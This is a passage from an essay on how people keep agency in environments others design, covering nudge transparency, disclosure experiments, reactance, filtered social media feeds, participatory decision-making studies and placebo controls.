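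The forecast is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for combining gradual human disempowerment with an assumption of uninterrupted AI progress. But the point about leverage doesn't depend on the forecast. The Planners need the dairy worker, or someone like her, to milk the cows, while a superintelligent caretaker might need nothing from the people it looked after.

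People can be needed and still go unheard, as the strikers at Pullman discovered. The company kept its works closed until August rather than negotiate, and the government helped defeat the boycott. Legal protection came much later. According to an introduction to the U.S. Strike Commission's *Report on the Chicago Strike*, a 1932 law gave unions full freedom of association and outlawed the kind of court order that had ended the strike.

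People can also keep their rights when nobody needs their work. Many states pay pensions to people who will never have another job. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote and have working relatives, whom the state does need. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, although oil has brought its government large revenues. This suggests that institutions can outlast some of the dependence that supported them, but Norway still relies on its workers, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't.

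### What a real say requires

On this view, then, a vote or a consultation restores agency only under fairly strict conditions:

- *Binding results.* The designer must sometimes have to do what residents decide when it would prefer something else. This requires at least partnership on Arnstein's ladder.
- *Important questions.* Residents must be able to raise questions themselves, including how the designer gets its power and how the community brings up its children.
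- *Real alternatives.* The options must differ in ways that matter to residents, and more than one must be acceptable.
- *Independent discussion.* Residents need information and places to meet that the designer doesn't control.
- *Actual answers.* People must give their own answers, be able to learn what others think, and be able to change their minds later.
- *Leverage.* The designer must be unable to cancel the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, whether because courts would stop it, because it needs the residents, or because they could leave and take something valuable with them.

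Few institutions fully meet all of these conditions, but a say that partly meets them can still be worth having. Pullman's tenants would have been better off with a rent committee, even one that could only delay an increase.

Meeting the conditions may also make a community less well run. Addams accepted that someone who insists on consent must move slowly and often settle for the best result that people will agree to. If the residents of Walden Two voted on the soup lesson, they might abolish it and raise more envious children. Having a vote would also not make the dairy worker an author of the result if she never used it. Lovett and Zuehl think that people who ignore politics miss out on democratic autonomy, even in a good democracy.

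## What people can do once they know they are being steered

Few people have a real say over the surroundings that others design for them. Some writers on nudging think that people can still resist being steered, but only if they can find out about it. If they are right, a designer who doesn't disclose the steering takes away people's power to resist it, and disclosure would restore that power.

### Whether people must notice a nudge to resist it

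De Marco and Douglas collect remarks from several authors into one argument:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. She can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent.
4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

The philosopher Yashar Saghai's account of resistance supports the second step. He thinks a person can easily resist a nudge if she can notice the pressure and hold back the inclination it triggers, and if nothing in her situation makes either of these take much effort.

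People mean at least four things by "transparent". Suppose an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out.

- *Hypothetical disclosure:* the employer would be able and willing to defend the policy publicly, including its purpose.
- *Actual disclosure:* the employer tells people about the default and its purpose.
- *Hypothetical awareness:* an employee, or at least a watchful one, could easily work it out.
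- *Actual awareness:* she knows.

An employer might be willing to explain a policy that nobody asks about, and a well-read employee might recognize a policy that the employer has hidden. The third step of the argument is true almost by definition if "transparent" means hypothetical awareness. It fails if the word means hypothetical disclosure, because an employer's willingness to answer questions doesn't help employees notice the policy.

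De Marco and Douglas mainly attack the second step. In their example, Giovanni wants his company's staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he secretly has the cafeteria put them at eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for something healthier and takes it. He doesn't know that the position of the food could influence him or that Giovanni arranged it, and he couldn't easily have found out. He still seems to have resisted the nudge without trouble.

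Jacob's colleague Liliana is on a diet and is tempted by the eye-level pudding, so her case avoids the objection that Jacob felt no temptation and had nothing to resist. She resists the pudding by reminding herself why she made her plan and how one exception leads to another. In another version of the example, she imagines that the pudding is mud, and wants it less. Like Jacob, she doesn't know about Giovanni's scheme.

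One could also object that Liliana resists her temptation and not the nudge, since she never intends to defy Giovanni. In a shorter version of the paper, De Marco and Douglas reply by distinguishing *intentional resistance*, where a person means to act against the nudge, from *contrary-act resistance*, where she intentionally does something that happens to go against it. Only intentional resistance requires awareness of the nudge, and they doubt that this kind of resistance matters much to whether a nudge is permissible. If a kinder Giovanni put the salad at eye level, and a diner easily took the pudding she would have had anyway, it is hard to see how he wronged her by not telling her his reasons.

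These examples refute the second step, but Jacob and Liliana both arrive with firm plans about what to eat. A colleague who has never thought about snacks would take the pudding, and learning about Giovanni's scheme might prompt her to form a view. Knowing about the steering therefore seems to matter more to people with few settled preferences of their own. It could matter even more to someone like the dairy worker, whose preferences came from the Planners.

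De Marco and Douglas add that disclosure might sometimes make a nudge harder to resist. If the employer explains the pension default, an employee may take it as expert advice, or think the matter through and find that the scheme suits her. "Harder" is a slightly odd word for this, because she can still leave as easily as before and has only learned of a reason to stay.

### Paying attention at the right moments

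Nobody could examine every nudge in a world full of them, so Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, ask what sort of attention we can reasonably expect of people. They think it would be absurd to put a notice beside every nudge. But a general announcement that the government uses nudges isn't enough. The philosopher Luc Bovens compares it to an announcement that the government sends subliminal messages, which people still couldn't detect.

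What people can do also depends on when they notice the influence. A driver who brakes for a pothole painted on the road discovers the trick only after it has worked. He probably won't brake there next week, though he may fall for another one elsewhere. Some influences stay hidden even afterwards, as when a surgeon tells a patient how many people survive an operation instead of how many die. Ivanković and Engelen cite a study by Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir suggesting that careful thought doesn't reliably protect people from such framing.

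They reject three standards of watchfulness. The first would require only what untrained people can do now, so we would have to give up every nudge that isn't obvious. The second would require training everyone to spot every nudge, which would take enormous effort and defeat one purpose of nudges, which is to save people's attention for more important decisions. The third would rely on a few experts to warn everyone else, who would then depend on them.

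One proposal would enable ordinary people to investigate when a nudge steers them toward something they don't want. Schools would teach the basics of how defaults and framing work, and governments would publish a registry of the techniques they use and the purpose of each. An applicant for a driving licence could then look up why organ donation is the default.

The registry wouldn't cover private companies unless the law extended it to them, and it would go out of date quickly if a designer kept making changes. Relying on people to notice when something feels wrong may also fail. Saghai cites evidence that people tend to notice conflicts with their goals when those goals are strong enough, but if the designer has shaped the goals, there may be no conflict to notice.

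### Steering people through their own good reasoning

A person can also reason well and still choose what the designer wants her to choose. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and the less profitable ones by the tills. The snacks by the entrance are worse but cost about the same. Many customers take the first snack that seems good enough. Psychologists call this *satisficing*, and it is a sensible way to choose a snack because comparing them all would waste time.

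These customers judge for themselves whether a snack is satisfactory. They can also drop the rule if they see a reason to, but most see none. Parmer thinks the grocer manipulates them anyway, because he relies on their good reasoning to get them to serve his ends. Requiring that their motives be authentic doesn't help, because a customer who wholeheartedly wants a quick snack is even less likely to stop and look further.

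Knowing about the layout would give her a reason to stop. Parmer calls it an *exclusionary* reason, one that cancels another consideration instead of outweighing it. Once she knows why the crisps are by the door, reaching them first no longer counts in their favour, and she can walk to the tills before deciding. Parmer notes that researchers hadn't directly tested whether such thoughts interrupt people's habits.

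She would lose some of the time that satisficing saves. Her knowledge also helps her only if the grocer hasn't already allowed for it. If he learns that suspicious customers head for the tills, he can move the profitable snacks there.

### Plans that still work when everyone knows them

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an official publishes a forecast and people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) whether such a forecast could still be correct. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked this question about election forecasts.

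Suppose drivers can enter a town by a bridge or a tunnel. Each morning the traffic office announces the share of drivers, *x*, that it expects to use the bridge. Some drivers avoid whichever route they expect to be busy, so the share who actually use the bridge is:

actual share = 0.8 − 0.5*x*

If the office announces that 80 per cent of drivers will use the bridge, only 40 per cent do, and if it announces 40 per cent, 60 per cent do. For the forecast to come true, the announced share *x* must equal the share who then use the bridge, 0.8 − 0.5*x*, so 1.5*x* = 0.8 and *x* is about 0.533. When the office announces 53.3 per cent, 53.3 per cent of drivers use the bridge, although they have all heard the forecast and some have changed their route because of it.

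In this case the office could even find the answer by accident. If it began by forecasting 80 per cent and then announced the previous day's result each day, its first six forecasts would be 80, 40, 60, 50, 55 and 52.5 per cent, getting steadily closer to 53.3.

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one correct forecast exists whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and people's reaction is *continuous*, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph, the line showing the outcome of each forecast must then cross the line on which forecast and outcome are equal. The office may still be unable to find the crossing point, because it has to know how people will react.

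Sometimes more than one forecast could come true if announced. Suppose people go to a street party only if they expect a crowd. Either "almost everyone will come" or "almost no one will come" could then prove correct once announced. An organiser who can choose between them can fill the street or keep it empty without lying. This may work even if everyone knows what she is doing, because a guest who stays at home when nobody else is going isn't making a mistake.

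A single person can be harder to forecast publicly than a crowd. Suppose Otto always does the opposite of what he hears he will do. If the office tells him he will take the bridge, he takes the tunnel, and vice versa. Neither announcement can come true, because his reaction jumps from one route to the other. The office can still predict his route correctly if it keeps the prediction from him. It can also easily steer him onto the bridge by telling him he will take the tunnel. People who know they are being steered therefore do better to decide what they want than to just refuse to do what the designer expects.

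Otto's case also complicates Diana's letter to Ernie. She could reveal her plan only if there were some letter that Ernie would still fulfil after reading it. If he were like Otto, she would have to create someone else or keep the plan to herself.

The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay drew a larger conclusion from predictions of this kind in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose a woman's brain works like clockwork, and a scientist calculates its complete future state, including her decision to order tea. If she came to believe the calculation, her brain would no longer be in the state he had calculated from. He might allow for this and find a description that would be accurate if she believed it, but only if she believed it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that no complete prediction of her choice is one she would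 be both right to believe and wrong to reject, and that in this sense the choice remains open to her.

MacKay gives people who accept that their brains are mechanical a reason to go on deliberating, whereas Cohen thinks Betty can't rationally deliberate about which button to press. But an onlooker who says nothing can know all along that the woman will order tea. MacKay's argument would also apply to a simple machine that lights a green lamp when told "red" and a red lamp when told "green", which few people would call free. His conclusion also depends on the prediction being complete. The prediction "you will order tea" alone could be true whether or not she believes it. Most designers need only predictions like this. For example, a supermarket expects its customers to buy milk, and they go on buying it after they learn that the supermarket expects them to.

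### What happens when experimenters tell people

Bovens suspected that nudges work best "in the dark", and several experiments have since tested this. In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon graduates and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. The paper gives two different figures for the number of participants, 758 and 1,027.

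Some participants were randomly assigned a form with the options for comfort already selected, and others a form with the options for prolonging life selected. Half learned about the defaults before filling in the form and half afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with no defaults. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and a feeding tube.

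| Form | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, warned beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |
| Second form, warned before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8 points |

The warning may have weakened the default's effect, but it didn't eliminate it. Among people who had a warning, the gap was statistically significant for the average and for dialysis, but not for the other four treatments individually. Loewenstein and colleagues had also told everyone that other participants had the opposite default, so people had little reason to treat their own as advice. The result for the second form is more surprising, because people knew what had happened and had to answer every question afresh, yet their answers still leaned towards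 the default after it had been removed.

When the form asked about their overall goal for care, over three-quarters chose comfort whichever default they were given. Like Jacob, they had probably made up their minds already. Real patients can be easier to influence. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave real directives to 132 seriously ill people. When comfort was the default goal, 77 per cent chose it, compared with 43 per cent when the default was to extend life.

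In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and others let laboratory participants give part of a payment to climate protection, with a default contribution of 8 euros. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both. None of these messages significantly changed how much people gave, and participants who received them didn't find the default more manipulative. The later meta-analysis lists comparisons of 333, 210 and 212 people from this paper.

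Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar ran experiments for *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), with roughly 100 to 220 people in each main comparison. Disclosure mostly made no difference to people's choices. According to Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, one exception came when people chose extras for an imaginary flat, where disclosure reduced the number of luxury extras they chose but not the number of green ones. Asking people to spell out their preferences before choosing weakened the effect of the defaults more successfully. This fits the cases of Jacob and Liliana, who resisted because they knew what they wanted.

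In a 2021 experiment by Erik Gråd and colleagues, fewer participants gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity when the researchers disclosed the default (50 per cent) than when they did not (62 per cent).

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, transparent nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This result isn't very secure. Two methods of correcting for unpublished studies reduced the difference to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also had a group with no nudge, they found no difference.

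About 88 per cent of the results concerned defaults, and only two came from field studies. Some of the messages also asked people to help the researchers, which probably made those people more cooperative. Michaelsen describes an experiment by Yavor Paunov and colleagues in which the disclosure message by itself influenced people at least as much as the default did. So there is decent evidence that telling people about a default usually doesn't destroy its effect, but much less evidence about what would happen if a supermarket labelled its shelves.

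### Whether disclosure makes people freer

Disclosure may change so little partly because people don't take it in. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the message they had just seen. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues (2023), about a third of participants noticed that the researchers had selected an option for them in advance. Even when a message pointed this out, just under 60 per cent noticed.

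Some people will also understand the message and agree with the nudge. Ivanković and Engelen see no problem if a default keeps its effect for this reason. They worry about people who understand the message, disagree, and still find the nudge hard to resist. All three groups could produce the same average result.

An average can also hide an improvement. Suppose 80 of a firm's 100 employees stay in its pension scheme by default, but ten of the 80 would rather keep the money. Of the 20 who left, ten would rather save but ticked the wrong box in a hurry. The firm then sends everyone a clear explanation, and both groups of ten correct their choices. Enrolment is still 80, so an experimenter comparing the totals would find no effect, although 20 more people are now doing what they want.

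Asking people whether they feel free doesn't settle the matter either. *The ethics of self-aware behavioural public policies* (John, 2023) cites a 2020 paper by Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder as evidence that transparency increases people's sense of autonomy, but Michaelsen reads the same paper as finding no change. The meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues fits Michaelsen's reading better. It found an average effect of 0.00 on 13 measures of how people saw the nudge, and no clear effect on how satisfied they were with their choices.

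Even if disclosure made people feel freer, they might be mistaken. John gives the example of a doctor who says the choice between three treatments is entirely up to the patient, but describes them in a way that clearly favours one. An invitation to reflect may then make the patient less suspicious than an open recommendation would.

To find out whether disclosure increases actual autonomy, researchers would need to know what people valued before they encountered the nudge. They could then check whether the people who changed their choices after disclosure were the ones the nudge had steered away from those values. For someone like the dairy worker, researchers would also have to ask whether her values were her own.

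### Pushing back

When people are steered away from something, they sometimes want it more. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this *reactance* in 1966. He thought that when people believe someone is threatening one of their freedoms, they are motivated to restore it, often by doing what that person doesn't want.

People seem to show reactance to a disclosed nudge when they object to it or to whoever is behind it. Ivanković and Engelen mention a study by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein that found signs of reactance among people who opposed the government's use of defaults. Telling people about a nudge only afterwards may also lower their opinion of whoever set it. According to Michaelsen, two experiments on defaults found this effect, while studies that told people in advance did not.

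Reactance might occasionally help someone, for example by leading a patient to write down what she wants rather than merely pick the opposite of the default. Chew (2023), in a conference poster on advance care planning, reports that people felt more reactance when they learned of a default that went against their own preference than when they had no default. Those who felt more reactance were also more interested in learning how to record their wishes.

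Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied a related reaction in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent had 120 points and could give some to a principal, who received double the amount given. The principal could require a minimum or leave the decision to the agent. When the principal required at least 10 points, agents gave about 17.5 on average, compared with about 23 when there was no minimum. The requirement stopped the least generous agents from giving nothing, but principals lost more than they gained because other agents gave less.

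Agents didn't hold back in the same way when the experimenters imposed the minimum. Frazier saw no virtue in leaving people's circumstances to chance, but these agents cared whether the person they were dealing with had chosen to restrict them. Many took that choice as a sign of distrust.

Later repetitions found a weaker effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people for *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012). Some agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but usually not enough to make control a bad idea. Schmelz later surveyed nearly 5,000 Germans during the first COVID-19 lockdown and reported in 2021 that people were less willing to accept some measures, such as vaccination, if the government enforced them, especially if they didn't trust the government. This suggests that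 hidden costs can matter outside the laboratory, though the survey measured only what people said they would do.

Reactance gives people some influence, because it gives designers a reason to be careful, but it gives them little control over what they get. An agent who cuts his gift from 23 points to 10 has punished the principal without removing the minimum. Someone who buys cigarettes mainly because the health minister told him not to is still basing his choice on what the minister wants.

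### Discovering that a feed is filtered

Researchers have used social media to watch people discover that an environment they use every day is designed. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published *"I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to \[her\]"*, a study of 40 Facebook users. Twenty-five of them didn't know that an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts they saw. The researchers built a tool that showed each user the filtered feed next to everything their friends had posted.

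Many of those who hadn't known that Facebook filtered their feed were surprised and angry at first. They were most upset to find that posts from family and close friends were missing. Some had thought that friends they rarely saw in their feed were keeping their distance, when Facebook had not shown them those friends' posts. Correcting that belief could save a friendship, so it is useful even if nothing else changes.

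By the end of the session, most participants were fairly satisfied with what the algorithm chose. When the researchers contacted them two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as they had been before they learned about the algorithm. But many used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. Some of that control was probably real, because they could now try to influence what the algorithm showed them. Facebook still decided how the algorithm responded, and could change it without telling them.

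This study was small and describes Facebook over ten years ago. Far more people now know that feeds are filtered, so recent experiments can show what happens to users who know at least this much. In one that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, it moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt about two points colder. The participants had agreed to take part and presumably knew that their feeds might change, but this didn't prevent the effect.

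In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The users knew which feed they had. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some current issues, but those who switched away from it didn't move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and those who left it kept following them, so they still saw the activists' posts in the chronological feed. To undo the algorithm's influence, these users would have had to review the accounts they followed and ask why they had chosen each one.

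## What having a say does for people in surroundings others designed

Telling people about a default mostly made little difference to what they chose, and it didn't change the default. Having a say is supposed to achieve more. It can give people *influence*, meaning that what they say changes a decision, and *recognition*, meaning that those in charge treat their opinions as worth hearing. Researchers often measure neither directly. They ask people whether they feel in control or think a procedure was fair, and people can answer yes even when nothing they say can affect the decision.

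### Plants and film nights

In 1973 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran a field experiment in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, published as *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make.

The home's administrator held a meeting on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, could arrange their rooms as they liked, and should speak up if they wanted something changed. They could pick a plant to look after and choose which of two nights to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. These residents also got a plant and a film, but the staff watered the plants and chose the night.

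Three weeks later, nurses rated 93 per cent of the fourth-floor residents as improved overall, compared with 21 per cent on the second floor. Ten people from the fourth floor and one from the second entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

Rodin and Langer reported in 1977 that after 18 months, 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor. This became the experiment's most famous result, and Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* was still reporting it in 2010. But Rodin and Langer had made a mistake in their significance test, and in 1978 they published a correction saying that the difference was only marginally significant. If the true death rate were the same on both floors, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 times in 100.

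Even that figure is too generous, because it is calculated as though residents had been assigned individually. Langer and Rodin randomly assigned whole floors, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. A kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on one floor could therefore look like an effect of the administrator's talk. The database also lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent.

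The fourth-floor residents gained a little influence, since they saw the film on the night they chose and their plants depended on them for water. But the administrator still ran the home, and residents of both floors were free to visit friends elsewhere in the building. Much of the difference between the floors lay in what the administrator told the residents. The improvement could have come from making choices, or from hearing the person in charge say that their choices mattered, which is closer to recognition. A small later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, doesn't separate these explanations either, because its 14 treated residents got both an encouraging message and real opportunities to exercise control.

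### When the visits stopped

People who decide when something will happen also know when to expect it, so control may help people partly by making life predictable. Richard Schulz tested this in *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976). He randomly divided about 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups and arranged for students to visit three of the groups over two months.

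| Group | Students visited | Resident knew when | Resident decided when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random | Yes | No | No |
| No visits | No | – | – |

In Schulz's study, residents who decided when students visited them ended up healthier, happier and more active than those who had random visits or none. But residents who only knew when to expect the students did about as well as those who decided. Each group had roughly ten people, so Schulz could easily have missed a moderate difference between these two groups. Still, the result suggests a home could provide much of the benefit by keeping to a timetable, even if residents had no say in it.

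Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to 42 months after the visits ended and published the results in 1978. The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two had stayed fairly stable. Loss of company can't be the whole explanation, because the residents with random visits had lost that too. Loss of control can't be the whole explanation either, because the residents who had only known the timetable also declined.

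Schulz and Hanusa suggested that their residents had come to expect a better life but owed it to visitors who then left, whereas Langer and Rodin had encouraged people to rely on themselves. Langer and Rodin's fourth-floor residents also kept their plants. If this explanation is right, a trial period of participation can leave people worse off than if nobody had asked them anything. Schulz's residents had control only as long as he chose to give it to them, the kind of dependence republican theorists object to.

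### Speaking when it is too late

People can appreciate a chance to speak even when they know it won't change anything. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley showed this in a laboratory experiment with fewer than 200 undergraduates, reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). The students drew up class timetables, and the experimenter set a target for how many they should complete. Some students gave their opinion on the target before the experimenter decided on it. Others were told that the target was final and could then say what they thought of it. The rest had no chance to comment.

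The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. But those who spoke only afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke.

This is good evidence that people value recognition, because the students who spoke afterwards had no influence over the target and knew it. The higher ratings from those who spoke beforehand suggest that people also value a chance to influence the outcome. But the stakes were low, and people might judge the fairness of an eviction differently from that of a timetable exercise.

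Recognition also seems to affect some judgements more than others. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) cites research showing that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the result seems fair, while their opinion of the institution that made it depends more on whether the procedure seems fair. A landlord could therefore improve his reputation by listening to tenants, even if they remained unhappy with the rent.

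People who have had a say often accept a disappointing result more readily, which Robert Folger and colleagues called the *fair process effect*. But in 1979 they also found a *frustration effect*: when participants learned that a peer also thought the result was unfair, having had a say stopped helping and could even make them more resentful. A person who hears nobody else complain may wonder whether she is being unreasonable. Once she finds that others agree with her, she has more reason to think that nobody was listening, so residents who can talk to one another are harder to placate.

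### Sham consultation

In *sham consultation*, the people in charge ask for opinions they don't intend to consider. Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel studied it in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation. Employees who thought managers consulted them only for show spoke up less and reported more conflict with colleagues. We can't tell from the survey which came first, since people in quarrelsome teams may be quicker to suspect their managers.

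Brice Corgnet and Roberto Hernán-González's *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen* (2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants playing workers tended to put in less effort after the person playing their boss asked what they wanted and then overruled them. Stacy Ulbig's *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008) similarly reports that people who feel they have a voice but no influence can trust government less than people who feel they have neither.

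These findings don't necessarily conflict with the experiment by Lind and colleagues, whose students liked being able to comment on a target that nobody would change. The experimenter had told those students that the target was final, whereas the organisers of a sham consultation imply that people's answers might matter when they won't. People can apparently feel respected when they are heard without being able to change the decision, as long as nobody misleads them about that, but they can feel insulted if someone does.

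Employees feel insulted by a sham consultation only if they find out it was a sham. Those who never suspect may be as satisfied as employees whose managers really listen, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of how much influence they have. A skilled designer could therefore get the benefits of consulting people without doing anything they ask.

### Voting on a rule and having it imposed

People who vote for a rule may obey it better than people who have it imposed on them even if voting doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Suppose 70 per cent of those who favour a fine for uncooperative behaviour will cooperate once it is in force, and 30 per cent of those who oppose it will, however the fine came about. A group of four that adopts the fine by three votes to one will have an average cooperation rate of 60 per cent. If a computer imposes the fine on groups chosen at random, and half of all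 people favour it, the average rate will be 50 per cent. The difference is a *selection effect*, because groups that vote for the fine contain more people who were already likely to cooperate under it.

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Participants in groups of four played a series of games in pairs. In each game, a player earned more by refusing to cooperate, but both players earned more if both cooperated than if neither did. Each group then voted on whether to fine anyone who refused to cooperate with a cooperative partner. A computer randomly determined whether the votes counted. If they didn't, it randomly determined whether the fine was imposed. Participants then learned whether there would be a fine and whether their votes or the computer had determined the outcome.

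The random step let Dal Bó and colleagues compare people who had voted the same way and ended up with the same rule. Those who had voted for the fine cooperated more when it came from the group's vote than when the computer imposed it. In an earlier version of the paper, the fine's effect on cooperation was 40 per cent greater when the group had chosen it. Dal Bó, Foster and Kenju Kamei reported in 2019 that they had replicated the main result.

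The experiment supports the idea that influence matters. Everyone expressed an opinion by voting, but the fine worked better when the votes had decided the outcome. Wounded pride is an unlikely explanation, since nobody had chosen to ignore the votes that didn't count.

However, part of the effect may come from information. If a group votes for the fine, each member learns that the others probably want to cooperate, which makes it safer for her to cooperate too. She couldn't learn this from a fine that the computer imposed. This benefit of voting wouldn't require anyone to feel like an author of the rule. Planners who wanted cooperative residents would have a practical reason to let them vote, whatever they thought about freedom.

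### Twenty minutes a week

*Participatory Practices at Work Change Attitudes and Behavior Toward Societal Authority and Justice* (2020), by Sherry Jueyu Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, reports two experiments, one in a Chinese factory and one among administrative staff at an American university, with 97 work groups and 1,924 workers in all. Wu and Paluck randomly chose some groups to hold a 20-minute participatory meeting each week for six weeks. In these meetings, the supervisor stepped aside while workers discussed problems, ideas and goals. Other groups kept their usual kind of meeting.

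A month after the meetings ended, workers from the participatory groups were less authoritarian and more critical of authority and of justice in society. They were also more willing to take part in political, social and family decisions. Wu and Paluck reported in another paper on the factory that participation raised productivity by about 10 per cent, and that the increase lasted at least nine weeks after the experiment.

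The workers gained modest influence. They could set their own goals and suggest better ways to do the job, but management still decided what the company paid and whether the meetings would continue. The higher productivity shows that the company benefited, but doesn't by itself show that the workers got anything they wanted.

The workers became more critical of authority, which we wouldn't expect if participation only made people feel better about their bosses. The evidence is mostly questionnaire answers, and a month isn't long. Even so, the result should worry a designer who hopes that a say in small matters will keep people from wanting a say in larger ones. George Pullman let his tenants choose their own wallpaper but didn't let them hold town meetings.

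### Buttons that may do nothing

Langer had earlier shown how readily people feel in control when they aren't. In an experiment she described in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets, some choosing their own and others taking the one they were given. Choosing didn't improve the odds, but when the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, the workers who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Perlmuter and Monty reviewed experiments on people and animals and concluded that a mere illusion of control can improve performance in a variety of situations.

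A *placebo control* is a button, switch or setting that seems to do something but doesn't. In 2004 the *New York Times* reported that more than 2,500 of New York City's 3,250 crosswalk buttons did nothing, because the city had switched to computer-controlled traffic lights and left the buttons in place.

In *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues showed people a social media feed with settings for adjusting it. Some settings worked and others changed the feed at random. Users were more satisfied when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't change as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

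The settings had no reliable effect and nobody was considering these users' wishes, so they had neither influence nor recognition. Yet they were happier than users without any settings. Their self-blame is worrying because a user who thinks she chose the wrong settings has no reason to complain to the designer. A placebo control can therefore be worse for her than a notice saying she can't change the feed.

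### A slight adjustment

Even very limited control can make people willing to rely on an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well school students had done on a maths test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

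In one experiment, 32 per cent of people chose to use a model when they couldn't alter its predictions, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In another experiment, people were about as keen to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by only 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10.

Unlike Vaccaro's users, these participants had real influence, because their adjustments changed the final prediction. They also tended to predict more accurately than people who couldn't adjust the model, since more of them used it. But they seemed to care much more about having some influence than about how much they had. Giving people a little influence could therefore help get a bad algorithm accepted as easily as a good one. For example, a company could let drivers change a route by one street and keep every other decision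 for itself.

### Finding out whether a control works

A single user can seldom tell whether her feed changed because she pressed a button or would have changed anyway, but researchers can find out by comparing many users. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation studied more than 22,000 YouTube users who had installed its browser extension, which added a button for rejecting a recommended video. The button sent a message to YouTube for some users and sent nothing for a comparison group.

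YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" option prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations compared with the inactive button, while "Not interested" prevented only 11 per cent. Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to stop YouTube recommending it. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of homepage recommendations on that topic, though it had little effect on those beside each video.

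The automated accounts simulated simple tastes and pressed the button persistently, which may partly explain why it worked better for them. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American users and found that 44 per cent didn't know the button existed. Users gain no influence from a working control if they don't know about it, and they can also feel influential when using a control that doesn't work.

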